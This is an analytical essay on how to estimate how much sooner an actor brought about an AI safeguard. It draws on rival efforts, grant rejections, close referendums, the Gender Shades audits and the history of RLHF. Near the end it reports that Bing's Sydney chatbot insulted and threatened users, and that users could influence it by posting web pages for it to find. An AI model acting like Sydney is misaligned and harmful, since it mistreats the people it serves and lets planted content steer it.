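Treating the observed gap as the winner's lead time gives an estimate of 2.1 years. If the losers spent all of the extra 1.4 years reacting to the winner's result, they would otherwise have finished about nine months after the winner. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because slow teams are more likely to still be working when a rival publishes, so part of the extra time may reflect their slowness rather than a change of plan.

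Proteins suit this kind of study because each has one correct structure and the database records when each team finished. AI safeguards can take many forms, so a losing team has more ways to change course, and it is harder to tell whether two teams were in the same race.

### Which way the record misleads

When the runner-up changes course, as many of these teams did, the observed gap is too long and the actor gets too much credit. The error is larger if the runner-up stops altogether, because it then looks as though nobody else would have produced the safeguard.

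Copying causes the opposite error. If a rival publishes six weeks after the actor, the short gap may suggest that the two worked independently and the actor gained almost no time. But the rival may have read the actor's paper and built its own version in a month, when it would otherwise have taken three years. Documents from before the actor's publication, such as dated drafts, code or grant applications, are the best way to tell whether the rival worked independently. A missing citation is weak evidence, because authors often leave out rivals they may well have heard of by the time they publish. In Hill and Stein's close races, where every loser had finished independently, only a third of the losing papers cited the winner.

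Abandoned rival projects are the hardest to find. The Protein Data Bank contains structures that never reached a journal, but it has no record of teams that gave up before uploading anything. Most fields lack even a record of unpublished results. So the list of rivals is likely to be too short, which makes the actor's lead time look too long.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps, but they introduce their own errors. When Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, the respondents put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%. The actual rate was about 3%. Researchers who overestimate the competition by this much will probably report more rivals, and closer ones, than existed. Rivals also have an obvious reason to say they had nearly finished. Both errors make the actor's lead time look too short, and there is no reason to expect them to exactly offset the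 error from missing projects.

### Setting limits on the date

Even a poor list of rivals can give a useful estimate if something else limits how early or how late the safeguard could have come. It could not have come before the things it depends on. *Timing Technology*, an essay by Gwern, collects cases of people having the right idea too early. Engineers showed videophones at the 1964 New York World's Fair, and their failure became a standard example of a product that nobody wanted. By 2012, Gwern's aunt was using her phone for video calls. Gwern thinks the early videophones failed because they weren't good enough.

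Virtual reality took even longer. Inventors foresaw it in the 1950s, when computers and screens were nowhere near adequate, and people kept trying and failing for decades. Someone in 1980 who estimated its arrival date by counting independent efforts would have found plenty and predicted it within a few years. The count would have been accurate, but each effort's chance of succeeding in a given year was close to zero until hardware improved.

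If the actor produced the safeguard, the prerequisites already existed, at least for the actor. They usefully limit how early a rival could have produced it only if the actor had something its rivals lacked. For example, a company might test a new safeguard on an AI model it has not released. If no outsider has access to a comparable model for another 18 months, the lead time is at least 18 months, unless another developer with such a model is working on the same safeguard.

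How long a safeguard's prerequisites had been available also helps in estimating when someone else would have produced it. If an actor produced it a month after the prerequisites became available, others may have been only a little slower. If the prerequisites had been available for decades, the chance of anyone producing it in a given year was evidently low. In an excerpt published by (Roughly) Daily, Potter gives the example of the maser, a forerunner of the laser that uses microwaves, whose scientific and technical ingredients existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

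The Oculus Rift, the virtual reality headset that finally succeeded, could also have come sooner. Its inventor, Palmer Luckey, who presented it to the public in 2012, said that someone could have built it in 2007 for a few thousand dollars but that nobody was paying attention. One arrival in five years suggests a rate of about 0.2 a year, and so an average wait of another five years without him. A single case is very weak evidence for a rate, and falling hardware prices would probably have attracted someone sooner, so five years is better treated as a rough upper estimate.

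Demand usually sets the later limit. Once customers, insurers or regulators will pay for a safeguard or insist on it, companies have a reason to build it whether or not anyone has built it before. In the invented example, suppose insurers begin in January 2023 to require records of what AI systems do, and a competent company needs six months to build the tool. The no-actor date is then probably no later than July 2023, which is three and a half years after the consultancy published.

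This limit works like the horizon in the capped average. It makes almost no difference with the three equal rivals, whose expected wait is a year, because one of them would very likely have finished before the limit. With no known rivals and a background rate of 10% a year, it cuts the expected wait from ten years to about three. Evidence about demand is therefore most useful when the analyst has found few rivals or none.

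The limit is only probable because companies can be slow to notice a market, as they were with headsets. It also fails if the actor created the demand. The insurers might have asked for records in 2023 only because the consultancy showed them in 2020 that such records were possible. Without the consultancy, they might have waited until after a costly accident, and the analyst would then have to estimate when that accident would have happened.

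## Estimating delay from cases where the help was absent

Counting rivals means guessing what people would have done without the actor. Sometimes researchers can instead observe cases that went without help, because a funder turned some applicants down, a referendum narrowly failed, or an audit covered only some companies. If those cases were otherwise like the ones that got help, the difference in when their safeguards arrived is an estimate of the lead time.

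### Firms that did not get a grant

Economists use "additionality" for whatever a subsidy achieves beyond what would have happened anyway. A subsidy has acceleration additionality if the firm would have done the project without the money, but later or more slowly. Falk (2004), in *Behavioural Additionality Effects of R&D-Subsidies*, looked for this effect in a 2003 survey of companies that had applied to the Austrian Industrial Research Promotion Fund. Companies that the fund had never turned down said what they would have done without a grant, while those it had turned down at least once said what they had actually done.

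| | Never rejected: what they expected | Rejected: what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Project unchanged | 15% | 22% |
| Project revised | 57% | 47% |
| Project cancelled | 28% | 31% |
| *Of those with a revised project:* | | |
| Later start | 32% | 43% |
| Longer project | 51% | 61% |
| Smaller project | 74% | 60% |
| Results available later | 63% | 64% |

The upper three rows cover 985 firms that had never been rejected and 421 that had. For the lower four rows, the numbers are 590 and 203. Rejected firms were about ten percentage points more likely to report a late start or a longer project than the other firms were to predict one. Falk concludes that delays "turn out much more severe than expected". But the survey counted delayed firms without recording how long the delays lasted, so a firm that started a week late counts the same as one that started three years late. The figures show that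 delays were more common than expected, but they can't be used to work out a lead time in months.

They also depend on the milestone. The two groups hardly differ in the date when results became available, which is probably the milestone that matters most to anyone outside the firm.

The ten-point gaps may reflect differences between the two groups of firms rather than how badly firms predict their own behaviour. The fund chose which firms to reject, and presumably it rejected weaker projects more often. A weak project may start late because its plan needs more work, or run long because the firm lacks the right staff. The table could look exactly the same if the firms without a rejection had predicted their own behaviour perfectly and the rejected projects were harder.

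Firms may also have answered strategically. A firm that receives subsidies wants them to continue, so it has a reason to exaggerate how much it needs them, but it may also be reluctant to admit that it depends on public money. Falk says that nobody can tell which motive is stronger. A comparison with rejected firms suggests that firms exaggerated, or at least misjudged, their dependence. Of the firms without a rejection, 61% said they would look for other public funding if the fund refused them, but only about a quarter of rejected firms did so. Falk warns that the second figure comes from a much smaller sample, about 300 firms, which leaves out those that cancelled.

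Chance is a smaller problem for the main results. With samples of this size, it would rarely produce gaps of ten points, though it could easily produce the small gap in cancellations. Some of the more detailed findings rest on very few firms. Falk reports that one in five companies with 100 to 249 employees finished early after a rejection. The published percentages imply that only about two dozen rejected companies of that size went ahead with a revised project, so one in five would be about five companies.

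Of all the rejected firms, 31% cancelled their projects, 22% went ahead unchanged, and about 30% went ahead but had their results later. The cancellation figure may be the most useful one for estimating a no-actor date, because evidence on the probability of "never" is so hard to find. If the late results came a year late on average (an invented figure) and the horizon is five years, the cancellations contribute 0.31 × 5 = 1.55 years to the capped average lead time and the delays contribute 0.3 years. The cancellations therefore make up more than four fifths of the total, and Falk's figures on later starts and longer projects affect only the rest.

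However, when an Austrian firm drops a plan for a better pump, another firm may still build one. The 31% is a reasonable guide to how often one team gives up when it loses its funding, but for an invention never to appear, every team has to give up.

Falk also checked the survey against the fund's own records, using the number of research staff as a rough sign of lasting change. A 1% increase in subsidy went with only 0.04% more research staff. At that rate, a firm with 40 researchers would need 62.5% more subsidy to hire one more. Staff numbers don't directly measure speed, and the records mostly cover firms that do research continuously. Even so, the contrast with the survey is a reason for some caution about what firms say a grant did for them.

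### Policies that narrowly lost

Rejected applicants differ from successful ones because somebody judged them worse. A study by Zach Freitas-Groff, highlighted by Cowen (2023) in *Persistence in policy*, largely avoids this problem by comparing policies that American voters narrowly passed with policies they narrowly rejected.

The method, regression discontinuity, works wherever a cut-off on a score decides who gets something. In a referendum, the score is the share of votes in favour and the cut-off is usually 50%. A policy that got 70% is a poor comparison for one that got 30%, because voters liked it far more and would probably have adopted it eventually anyway. But a policy with 50.3% and one with 49.7% were about equally popular, and rain on polling day might have reversed either result. The researcher estimates how the later outcome varies with vote share on each side of the cut-off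 and looks for a jump at the cut-off. If nothing else changes abruptly there, the jump is the effect of passing.

*Credibility and Policy Convergence* applies the same reasoning to elections to the US House of Representatives between 1946 and 1994. It treats the winning party in a close race as nearly random, so that differences in how the winners later voted in Congress reflect their party rather than the kind of district that elected them.

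Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies voted on since 1900 where the result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, and traced whether each policy, or some version of it, was in force in later years. Many of the policies that narrowly failed became law within the first few years or decades, but few did after that. A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed.

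Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop paying attention. A referendum temporarily draws public attention to a question, and afterward the result tends to stand, whichever side won, because few people care enough to reopen the matter. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds after living with a policy.

These percentages are two points on a pair of adoption curves, so they can be converted into time gained. The gap between the curves starts close to 100 percentage points, because the winning policies are in force and the losing ones are not, and is still about 40 points after a century. A gap of at least 40 points over 100 years gives an average of at least 40 extra years in force for each narrow win. Freitas-Groff's figure is at least 100 years, which requires the trend to continue beyond the century that the data cover. Some of the gap reflects whether winning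 policies were later repealed, and the rest reflects how long the losing ones took to return, if they ever did.

Charity evaluators usually assume a much shorter delay. When they credit a campaign with a new law or a corporate pledge, they often suppose that the same change would have come four or five years later anyway. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, put the figure for corporate welfare pledges at 5.6 years on average, with a subjective range of 1.6 to 14 years. It based this on how long a new law or a shift in customer demand would take to produce a similar result. One evaluator of ballot initiatives deliberately chose a cautious figure of four years, because the benefits still looked large on that assumption. Freitas-Groff concluded that the conventional figure is too low by more than a factor of ten.

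Grilo, whose formula for adoption curves appeared earlier, objected that this overstates the benefit. In an evaluator's model, the number of years and the benefit per year are not independent. A policy may stay in force for a century while doing less and less, because technology changes or other developments would have achieved much of the same result. An evaluator who knows this may use a short period at full benefit to stand in for a long period of shrinking benefit. Grilo would prefer to model the shrinking directly.

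If the annual benefit of a law falls by about 18% a year, its total benefit over a century equals five years at the original level. An evaluator who assumed five years would be right about the total, even though the law lasted 20 times as long. If the benefit falls by only 2% a year, the total equals about 43 years at the original level, and the conventional five years is far too low. Freitas-Groff accepted that the two numbers depend on each other, but thought that for most issues the correction would bring 150 years down to somewhere between 50 and 100, not to five or ten. Neither of them had data on how fast benefits fade, and a study of whether laws remain in force doesn't measure that.

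The dispute matters less when the horizon is short. If a safeguard will be useless after five years, perhaps because the systems it was designed for will be gone, its capped average lead time cannot exceed five years, whatever happened to American referendums over the following century. The estimate then depends on how many narrowly defeated referendums passed in the first five years, which the hundred-year figures don't show.

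There are other reasons to be cautious about using the hundred-year figure elsewhere. It applies to close votes. In a simulation that Freitas-Groff added to a later version of the paper, policies with more than 55% support had an effect about 25% smaller after a century, because popular policies are more likely to pass eventually. Policies that drew more news coverage beforehand, or that affected more people directly, were also less persistent. A rule about a technology that is constantly in the news may therefore get a second chance sooner than a rule about a subject that gets little coverage.

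The pattern also differs for policies that legislators can water down. For taxes and for laws passed by the US Congress, Freitas-Groff saw hints that a weaker version often passed later, in which case defeat delayed and weakened the policy but did not prevent it. For federal regulations, Freitas-Groff guessed that the pattern would be broadly similar to that for referendums, with a somewhat greater chance of a weaker rule.

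The study also measures the effect of winning a vote that was going to take place anyway. A campaign achieves more if it puts a question on the ballot that nobody else would have. Using a method that allows for repeated attempts, Freitas-Groff estimated that successfully proposing a policy has an effect about 50% larger than passing one already on the ballot. That estimate relies on the strong assumption that winning has the same effect on the first attempt as on the tenth.

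### Companies left out of an audit

A study of face-analysis software compares companies that came under public pressure with companies that did not. Developers have long since replaced the software, but the study deals directly with an AI safeguard.

Face-analysis programs guess traits such as a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and named the companies in their results. The programs almost never misjudged the sex of lighter-skinned men but often misjudged that of darker-skinned women.

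Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error in the first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
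| IBM | yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | no | no test | 31.4% |
| Kairos | no | no test | 22.5% |

Raji and Buolamwini report that all three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. The improvement was large, and largest for the group the audit had singled out. Overall error rates in August 2018 were 0.5% for Microsoft, 1.6% for Megvii and 4.4% for IBM, compared with 8.7% for Amazon and 6.6% for Kairos, which the audit had not named.

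This is decent evidence that the audit had an effect, but it does not give a lead time. Seven months is the companies' response time, which would be the same whatever they would have done without the audit. A company that would otherwise have fixed its program in the eighth month gained about a month, and one that would never have looked at the problem gained far more.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos only partly fills this gap. It shows how far behind those companies were on a single date, but a lead time is the time between the dates when two companies reached the same level of performance. To calculate one, somebody would have had to keep testing Amazon's program until its error rate fell to, for example, 5%, and in August 2018 it was still far above that. If a named company had reached 5% in March, and Amazon is a fair guide to how that company would have behaved without the audit,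 the lead time was at least five months, but the comparison can't give an upper limit.

It is hard to judge whether Amazon is a fair comparison, because the first audit didn't test its program. If its error rate was 32% then, it did not improve while the audited companies did, but if the rate was 50%, it improved about as much as Microsoft without being audited. The difference in 2018 could therefore reflect an earlier difference between the companies as well as the effect of the audit. With three companies in one group and two in the other, one unusual company can also change the result.

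Buolamwini and Gebru published their audit openly, so staff at Amazon and Kairos could read it too. If it prompted them to start work on the problem, the comparison understates what the audit achieved. The comparison could also overstate the audit's effect, because it used the same photographs, posed portraits of politicians, twice. A company that knew the test could improve its score on such portraits without improving as much on pictures from a street camera.

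### Why nobody can say which company moved

Suppose a better study found that the companies in an audit fixed their software six months sooner, on average, than similar companies outside it. That wouldn't mean the audit gained six months at each company, and no amount of data on when companies made the fix would be enough to show that it did.

Epidemiologists studying harmful exposures found that a comparison group cannot always show whether an exposure brought cases forward or caused new ones. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine former soldiers exposed to radiation by a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, none in the first five years and six in the last five. A perfect comparison group would have had 18 cases. The radiation may have brought every case forward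 by five years, in which case it contributed to all 24, and the last six would otherwise have occurred after the 20-year period. Or it may have caused six cases outright and had no effect on the other 18. Both possibilities predict the same figures, and only knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia could decide between them.

The same reasoning applies to companies adopting a safeguard as to soldiers developing a disease. If 24 named companies have adopted a safeguard by some date, compared with 18 in a similar group that was not named, the naming may have sped up adoption at all 24 companies or at only six.

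Greenland and Robins distinguish "excess" cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure, from "etiologic" cases, to which the exposure contributed at all, even by making them happen slightly sooner. Counting excess cases has the same flaw as the all-or-nothing test. A study that ran for 120 years would find no excess deaths even from rabies, because all the victims would have died by then anyway.

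Counting etiologic cases has the opposite flaw. In another of their examples, a machine gun kills a soldier just before a shell explodes in his trench. His death counts as one case whether the bullet shortened his life by ten seconds or 70 years.

Total time avoids both flaws, and group data can reveal it. Robins and Greenland proved this in 1991, and Morfeld, in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, gives a simpler proof using pairs of perfectly matched twins in which only one twin is exposed to the hazard. Comparing all the exposed twins with all the unexposed twins gives the right total of years lost, even if the researcher doesn't know who is whose twin, but it doesn't give the right figure for each pair.

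An invented audit with the same structure shows why. It names two companies, P and Q, which fix their software after 4 and 10 months. Two similar companies that it doesn't name take 10 and 16 months. The total time gained is (10 + 16) − (4 + 10) = 12 months. If P would have taken 10 months without the audit and Q 16, each gained six months. But if P would have taken 16 months and Q 10, P gained a year and Q gained nothing. The four observed dates are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to work out how much time each company gained.

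Randomly choosing which companies to name would not help. Hammitt, Morfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost*, apply the result to air pollution and point out that even a randomised trial cannot show how many deaths the pollution brought forward. They explain that a trial could not distinguish everyone dying a little earlier from a few people dying much earlier while most are unaffected.

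The share of cases affected could fall anywhere in a wide range. If R is the death rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, researchers usually attribute a fraction (R − 1)/R of deaths to the exposure, which is one half when R is 2. Hammitt and colleagues show that the true share of deaths that came early could be as high as 100% or as low as 1/e times the usual figure, which is about 18% when R is 2. If named companies fixed their software at twice the monthly rate of the others, the audit might likewise have affected every named company or fewer than one in five.

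The total cannot be divided by age or by cause of death either. An auditor therefore could not tell from the dates alone whether most of the gain came from companies that acted quickly or from those that acted slowly. Morfeld's proof also assumes that the exposure never postpones a death. But public naming might sometimes delay a fix, for instance because a company's lawyers fear that changing the product would look like admitting fault. The average would then combine gains at some companies with losses at others.

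For many purposes, none of this is a problem. Someone deciding whether to pay for another audit can use the 12 months without knowing how P and Q shared them. Hammitt and colleagues make a similar point about valuing cleaner air, as long as nobody can identify in advance who stands to gain more or less. If only the number of companies with a safeguard by a particular date matters, comparing 24 with 18 is enough.

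An average across companies does not show how long any one company would have taken. The auditor cannot use it to show that Q would have taken 16 months, nor can Q use it to show that it was about to act anyway. Either claim needs evidence from inside Q, such as a dated work plan, a budget request or a test version of the new software from before the audit. Without such records, any estimate of how many months sooner IBM acted because of the audit is a guess, even if the average for all companies is accurate.

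### Repeating these studies for AI safeguards

Falk's survey would be the easiest to repeat. A foundation that funds AI safety research has a list of everyone it turned down, and could ask each of them what became of the project. It should ask for dates, which the Austrian survey did not collect, and whether anyone else produced the same thing. It should also compare rejected and funded projects that its reviewers scored about equally.

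The answers would measure the effect of one grant. They would probably understate the effect of the whole foundation, because a single rejected applicant can often find money elsewhere. But if the foundation had never existed, all its grantees would have been competing for money from the same few alternatives.

A foundation with a strict cut-off score could go further and use regression discontinuity, but few have enough applications close to the line. With ten projects on each side, a single team finishing three years late by chance raises its group's average delay by almost four months. Freitas-Groff needed more than a century of referendums from several states to get enough close cases.

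Legislative votes on AI laws are a less suitable source than referendums. Party leaders often know beforehand how members will vote, and can withdraw or amend a bill that is about to lose. Bills that pass narrowly may therefore have more skilful sponsors, who would probably also have succeeded sooner at the next attempt if the bill had failed.

The audit design suits AI safeguards best, as long as the auditor plans the comparison in advance. An organisation that wants to publish safety test results for ten developers could test all ten privately in the same week and draw lots to decide which five to name first. It could then retest all ten every month with new questions and name the other five after six months. The first round of tests would supply the early results that were missing for Amazon and Kairos, and drawing lots would prevent the auditor from choosing companies that were about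 to improve anyway. The delay would leave the customers of five developers uninformed for six months, which would be hard to justify if the tests found something dangerous.

Developers who know that their turn is coming may also start work early, which would make the comparison understate the effect of naming. Ten developers are still a small sample, though there are few others at the frontier of AI to include. Drawing lots among developers can only estimate what publicity adds once a test exists. It can't show when someone else would have devised the test, because the test already exists for all ten developers.

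## RLHF-based assistant training

No one randomly assigned RLHF to some companies and not others, so no comparison group shows how long companies would have taken to develop it on their own. Most of the evidence about when RLHF would have arrived without the actor being credited comes from rival efforts, and some comes from a chatbot that Microsoft probably released without RLHF.

The actor here is the group behind the 2017 paper, together with the OpenAI team that later applied its method to language models. The safeguard, broadly defined, is any training that uses people's judgements of a model's own answers to make later answers more helpful and less objectionable. A narrower definition also requires a reward model that scores answers and reinforcement learning (trial and error) to raise those scores. Other groups met the broad definition fairly early, but hardly anyone outside the actor's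 circle met the narrow one with a general assistant before 2023.

### From TAMER to ChatGPT

In 2008, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin presented TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program act and scores its actions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the scores train a reward model, which the program uses to learn how to act. In a 2011 paper cited in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), French researchers used comparisons instead of scores. People find comparisons easier to give than scores, although *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that comparisons are harder for programs to use.

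Learned rewards and comparisons both existed before 2017. In June of that year, Christiano and colleagues published a method that combined them with deep neural networks and needed human judgements on less than 1% of what the programs did. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that most machine-learning researchers he talked to at the time thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He considered using artificial feedback first, but his manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real people would make a more compelling demonstration.

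Applying the method to language took another two years. In mid-2017 Christiano and a colleague, Alec Radford, tried it on an older type of language model, but the results did not look good enough to pursue. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, an estimate he now calls about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in 2017, assembled a larger team in 2018. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time.

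Daniel Ziegler and colleagues on that team published their results in September 2019. They used 5,000 human comparisons to train GPT-2 to continue a text in a chosen style. Summarising went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy sentences from the original.

In September 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI reported much better summaries: people preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to those the posters had written themselves. Christiano, who had taken over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, thought the method now looked ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the product work, which resulted in InstructGPT, the model that followed written instructions, in January 2022.

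InstructGPT needs two dates. Ouyang and colleagues' research models used reinforcement learning, but OpenAI later disclosed that the models it had been offering to customers were trained to imitate human-written answers and model answers that had received top marks. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* contrasts one of these, text-davinci-002, with its successor, text-davinci-003, which used a reward model and reinforcement learning. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in late November 2022 and ChatGPT a few days later, on 30 November. RLHF in the narrow sense therefore took about ten months to get from a published assistant to one that the public could use.

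### Who else was working on it

The efforts below are the main possible rivals. Most that came closest to the full method for assistants had close ties to the actor.

| Effort | Date | Method | Independent of the actor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COACH, Brown University | January 2017 | People praised or corrected a program as it acted | Yes |
| Deep TAMER, US Army Research Laboratory and Austin | September 2017 | TAMER with deep neural networks | Probably |
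| Translation, Heidelberg University | May 2018 | Reward model from human ratings, then reinforcement learning | Mostly |
| Dialogue, MIT and Google | Mid-2019 | Rewards from signs of how users felt about a conversation | Partly |
| Summaries, Technical University of Darmstadt | September 2019 | Reward model from human ratings, then reinforcement learning | Mostly |
| Instruction tuning, Google and others | September 2021 | Imitation of answers in existing datasets | Yes, but a different method |
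| LaMDA, Google | January 2022 | Human ratings used to filter and rank answers | Mostly |
| Assistant, Anthropic | April 2022 | Full RLHF | No |
| Sparrow, DeepMind | September 2022 | Full RLHF | No |

Anthropic is the clearest exclusion. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, including Amodei and Tom Brown, who both co-wrote the 2017 paper. Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind never released to the public, has less obvious ties to the actor. Three of the 2017 authors worked at DeepMind, and Irving helped lead Sparrow after moving there. Without the actor, neither company would have had the same people working on the same idea.

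The university groups are better evidence. Researchers at Heidelberg had been improving translation programs with simple feedback since 2015. In 2018 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues there trained a reward model on human ratings of just 800 translations and used it to improve a translation program through reinforcement learning. Florian Böhm of Darmstadt and colleagues did much the same for summaries, and posted their paper about two weeks before Ziegler and colleagues. Both groups could have read the 2017 paper and may have drawn on it, but they had their own reasons for working on the problem and would probably have developed their methods without it.

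University groups did not have models like GPT-3, or the money to hire dozens of people to rate answers. One could have published the method, but a company would then have had to notice it and apply it to a general assistant.

Google came closest to building an assistant of its own. Its staff and contractors rated LaMDA's answers on qualities such as whether they were sensible, interesting and safe. Google then trained the model to predict those ratings, discarded candidate answers with low safety scores, and showed the user the highest-scoring one left. The trained predictor was very nearly a reward model, though Google did not use reinforcement learning. The LaMDA paper appeared on 20 January 2022, a week before OpenAI announced InstructGPT, so on the broad definition the actor gained almost no time at that milestone.

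Instruction tuning is a weaker substitute for RLHF. A developer takes existing collections of questions and answers, rewrites them as instructions, and trains a model to imitate the answers. The model gets better at doing what people ask, but it gets no feedback on which of its own answers were rude, false or dangerous. Instruction tuning matters to the no-actor date mainly because it removed some of the commercial need for RLHF.

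### Christiano and Habryka

Christiano's post set off a long argument with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and valued ChatGPT's effect at $10 billion of investment. Both thought RLHF had mattered, but they disagreed about what companies would have used in its place.

Christiano's group worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and he thought others would have done it "later when it mattered". He had told Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2021 that it was "the most basic thing you can do". It requires only that a person can tell which of two results is better. An idea that simple is unlikely to stay undiscovered for long once companies have a use for it.

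Habryka pointed out that no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had built its own RLHF system by the time of ChatGPT. He set Anthropic aside because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he gave the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT as 1.5 years, but OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, so the gap was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. If unconnected developers had together been expected to produce two such systems a year, the chance of seeing none in two and a half years would have been under 1%. At one a year it would have been about 8%, and at 0.4 a year about 37%.

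Sparrow does not count as a counterexample, although it appears to be one. Habryka had asked for teams that were not "downstream" of Christiano's involvement, and Irving's move to DeepMind made Sparrow's team downstream.

The long gap has an explanation besides difficulty. OpenAI had published RLHF in 2019 and improved it in 2020, so other developers could have copied it, but they evidently didn't think it was worth the trouble. This fits Christiano's claim that people would do it when it mattered, but it also means that the date depends on when it would have started to matter. A chatbot that succeeded without RLHF would have created demand for better-behaved chatbots more or less on schedule. But if chatbots needed RLHF to succeed, there might have been no popular chatbot to create that demand.

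Christiano pointed to John Schulman, another OpenAI researcher, as someone who would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good." He believed that a team led by Schulman had built ChatGPT. Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

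Who is right depends partly on whose credit one is measuring. Schulman's team is a plausible backup for Christiano and his collaborators, but not for OpenAI as a whole. The team had the necessary skills, since Schulman had led the development of the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. But he also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, so by 2022 he was hardly working independently.

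Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether imitation would have been good enough. Christiano thought that training a model on good examples of dialogue would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. He had seen comparisons of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 that suggested "real but modest effects". He thought ChatGPT impressed people mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, and because the public had not noticed how far language models had come. Habryka replied that RLHF lets a developer train for many more kinds of behaviour. He thought that writing enough good examples would have been painful, and would have given less control over the controversial remarks that had made earlier chatbots fail. Christiano thought those chatbots had failed because the models behind them were far weaker.

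Christiano had sounded less enthusiastic about imitation in 2021, when he told Filan that copying a human operator was "not actually that good a strategy", even for tasks the operator can do. This is compatible with his 2023 statement, which was about what companies needed at the time to sell a product, but it suggests that imitation would eventually have fallen short.

Ouyang and colleagues trained models of the same size with reinforcement learning and with imitation alone, and their contractors preferred the answers from reinforcement learning. This is a fairer test than comparing ChatGPT with GPT-3, which differed in many other ways. However, one participant in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones, and that companies base release decisions largely on fear of bad answers. If so, an average preference score,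 which reflects typical answers, would miss much of what RLHF contributed.

The comparison between text-davinci-002 and its successor has a different flaw, which is that text-davinci-002 was already trained with human feedback. OpenAI trained it partly on model answers that people had rated highly, and some participants in the discussion would have called that a form of RLHF. Anyone who takes the comparison as proof that imitation is nearly as good as RLHF has to assume that OpenAI would have collected those ratings anyway.

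One critic in effect applied the all-or-nothing test to RLHF. Christiano replied, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He also thought his group had steered people towards a cleaner method. A hackier one might not have let developers easily change what they were rewarding.

### What Sydney showed

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot used an early version of GPT-4 and sometimes called itself Sydney. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. According to Fortune (2023), a user in India had reported similar behaviour on a Microsoft support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. He wrote that Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

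Habryka saw this as a test of his argument. He relied on a guess by Gwern, who writes essays on the timing of technology, that Microsoft had trained Sydney to imitate sample dialogues instead of using RLHF. If the guess was right, Sydney was trained with the next best alternative to RLHF. Habryka called Sydney "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

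The guess has some support. Sydney tended to repeat itself, as language models without RLHF often do. A Microsoft manager's public account of the safety work described fine-tuning, testing and filters, but did not mention RLHF. Microsoft also had little time to build its own RLHF system once ChatGPT had made a chatbot urgent. But later accounts of the launch disagree on this point. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of AI companies, suggested in Communications of the ACM that Microsoft might have put an existing RLHF model on top of a newer language model "and it just didn't work". If so, Sydney would show that RLHF can fail, but would not be evidence about the alternative.

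Christiano agreed that Microsoft had probably not used RLHF, but replied that it had trained Sydney badly. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 without RLHF, as Google had the early 2022 version of LaMDA, and neither model repeated itself the way Sydney did. He argued that Microsoft could therefore have done much better by training Sydney to imitate highly rated answers. Habryka found this plausible but remained sceptical, and offered to bet that with more imitation training and no RLHF, Sydney would still have far worse failures than ChatGPT.

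Christiano's reply is good, and other evidence supports it. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* that he was surprised by how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be, and raised the possibility that larger models are harder to correct. International Business Times' *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* relays a report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch. Sydney also searched the web as it talked, which ChatGPT could not do at the time, so users could influence it by posting pages for it to find. Because Sydney had a different model, a hurried schedule and live search, comparing it with ChatGPT can't isolate the effect of leaving out RLHF.

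But without the actor, the world would have got whatever substitute companies in a hurry were willing to release, not necessarily the best one possible. Sydney is decent evidence of what such companies would release. LaMDA suggests that a careful company could do better, although Google was so cautious that it kept LaMDA from the general public.

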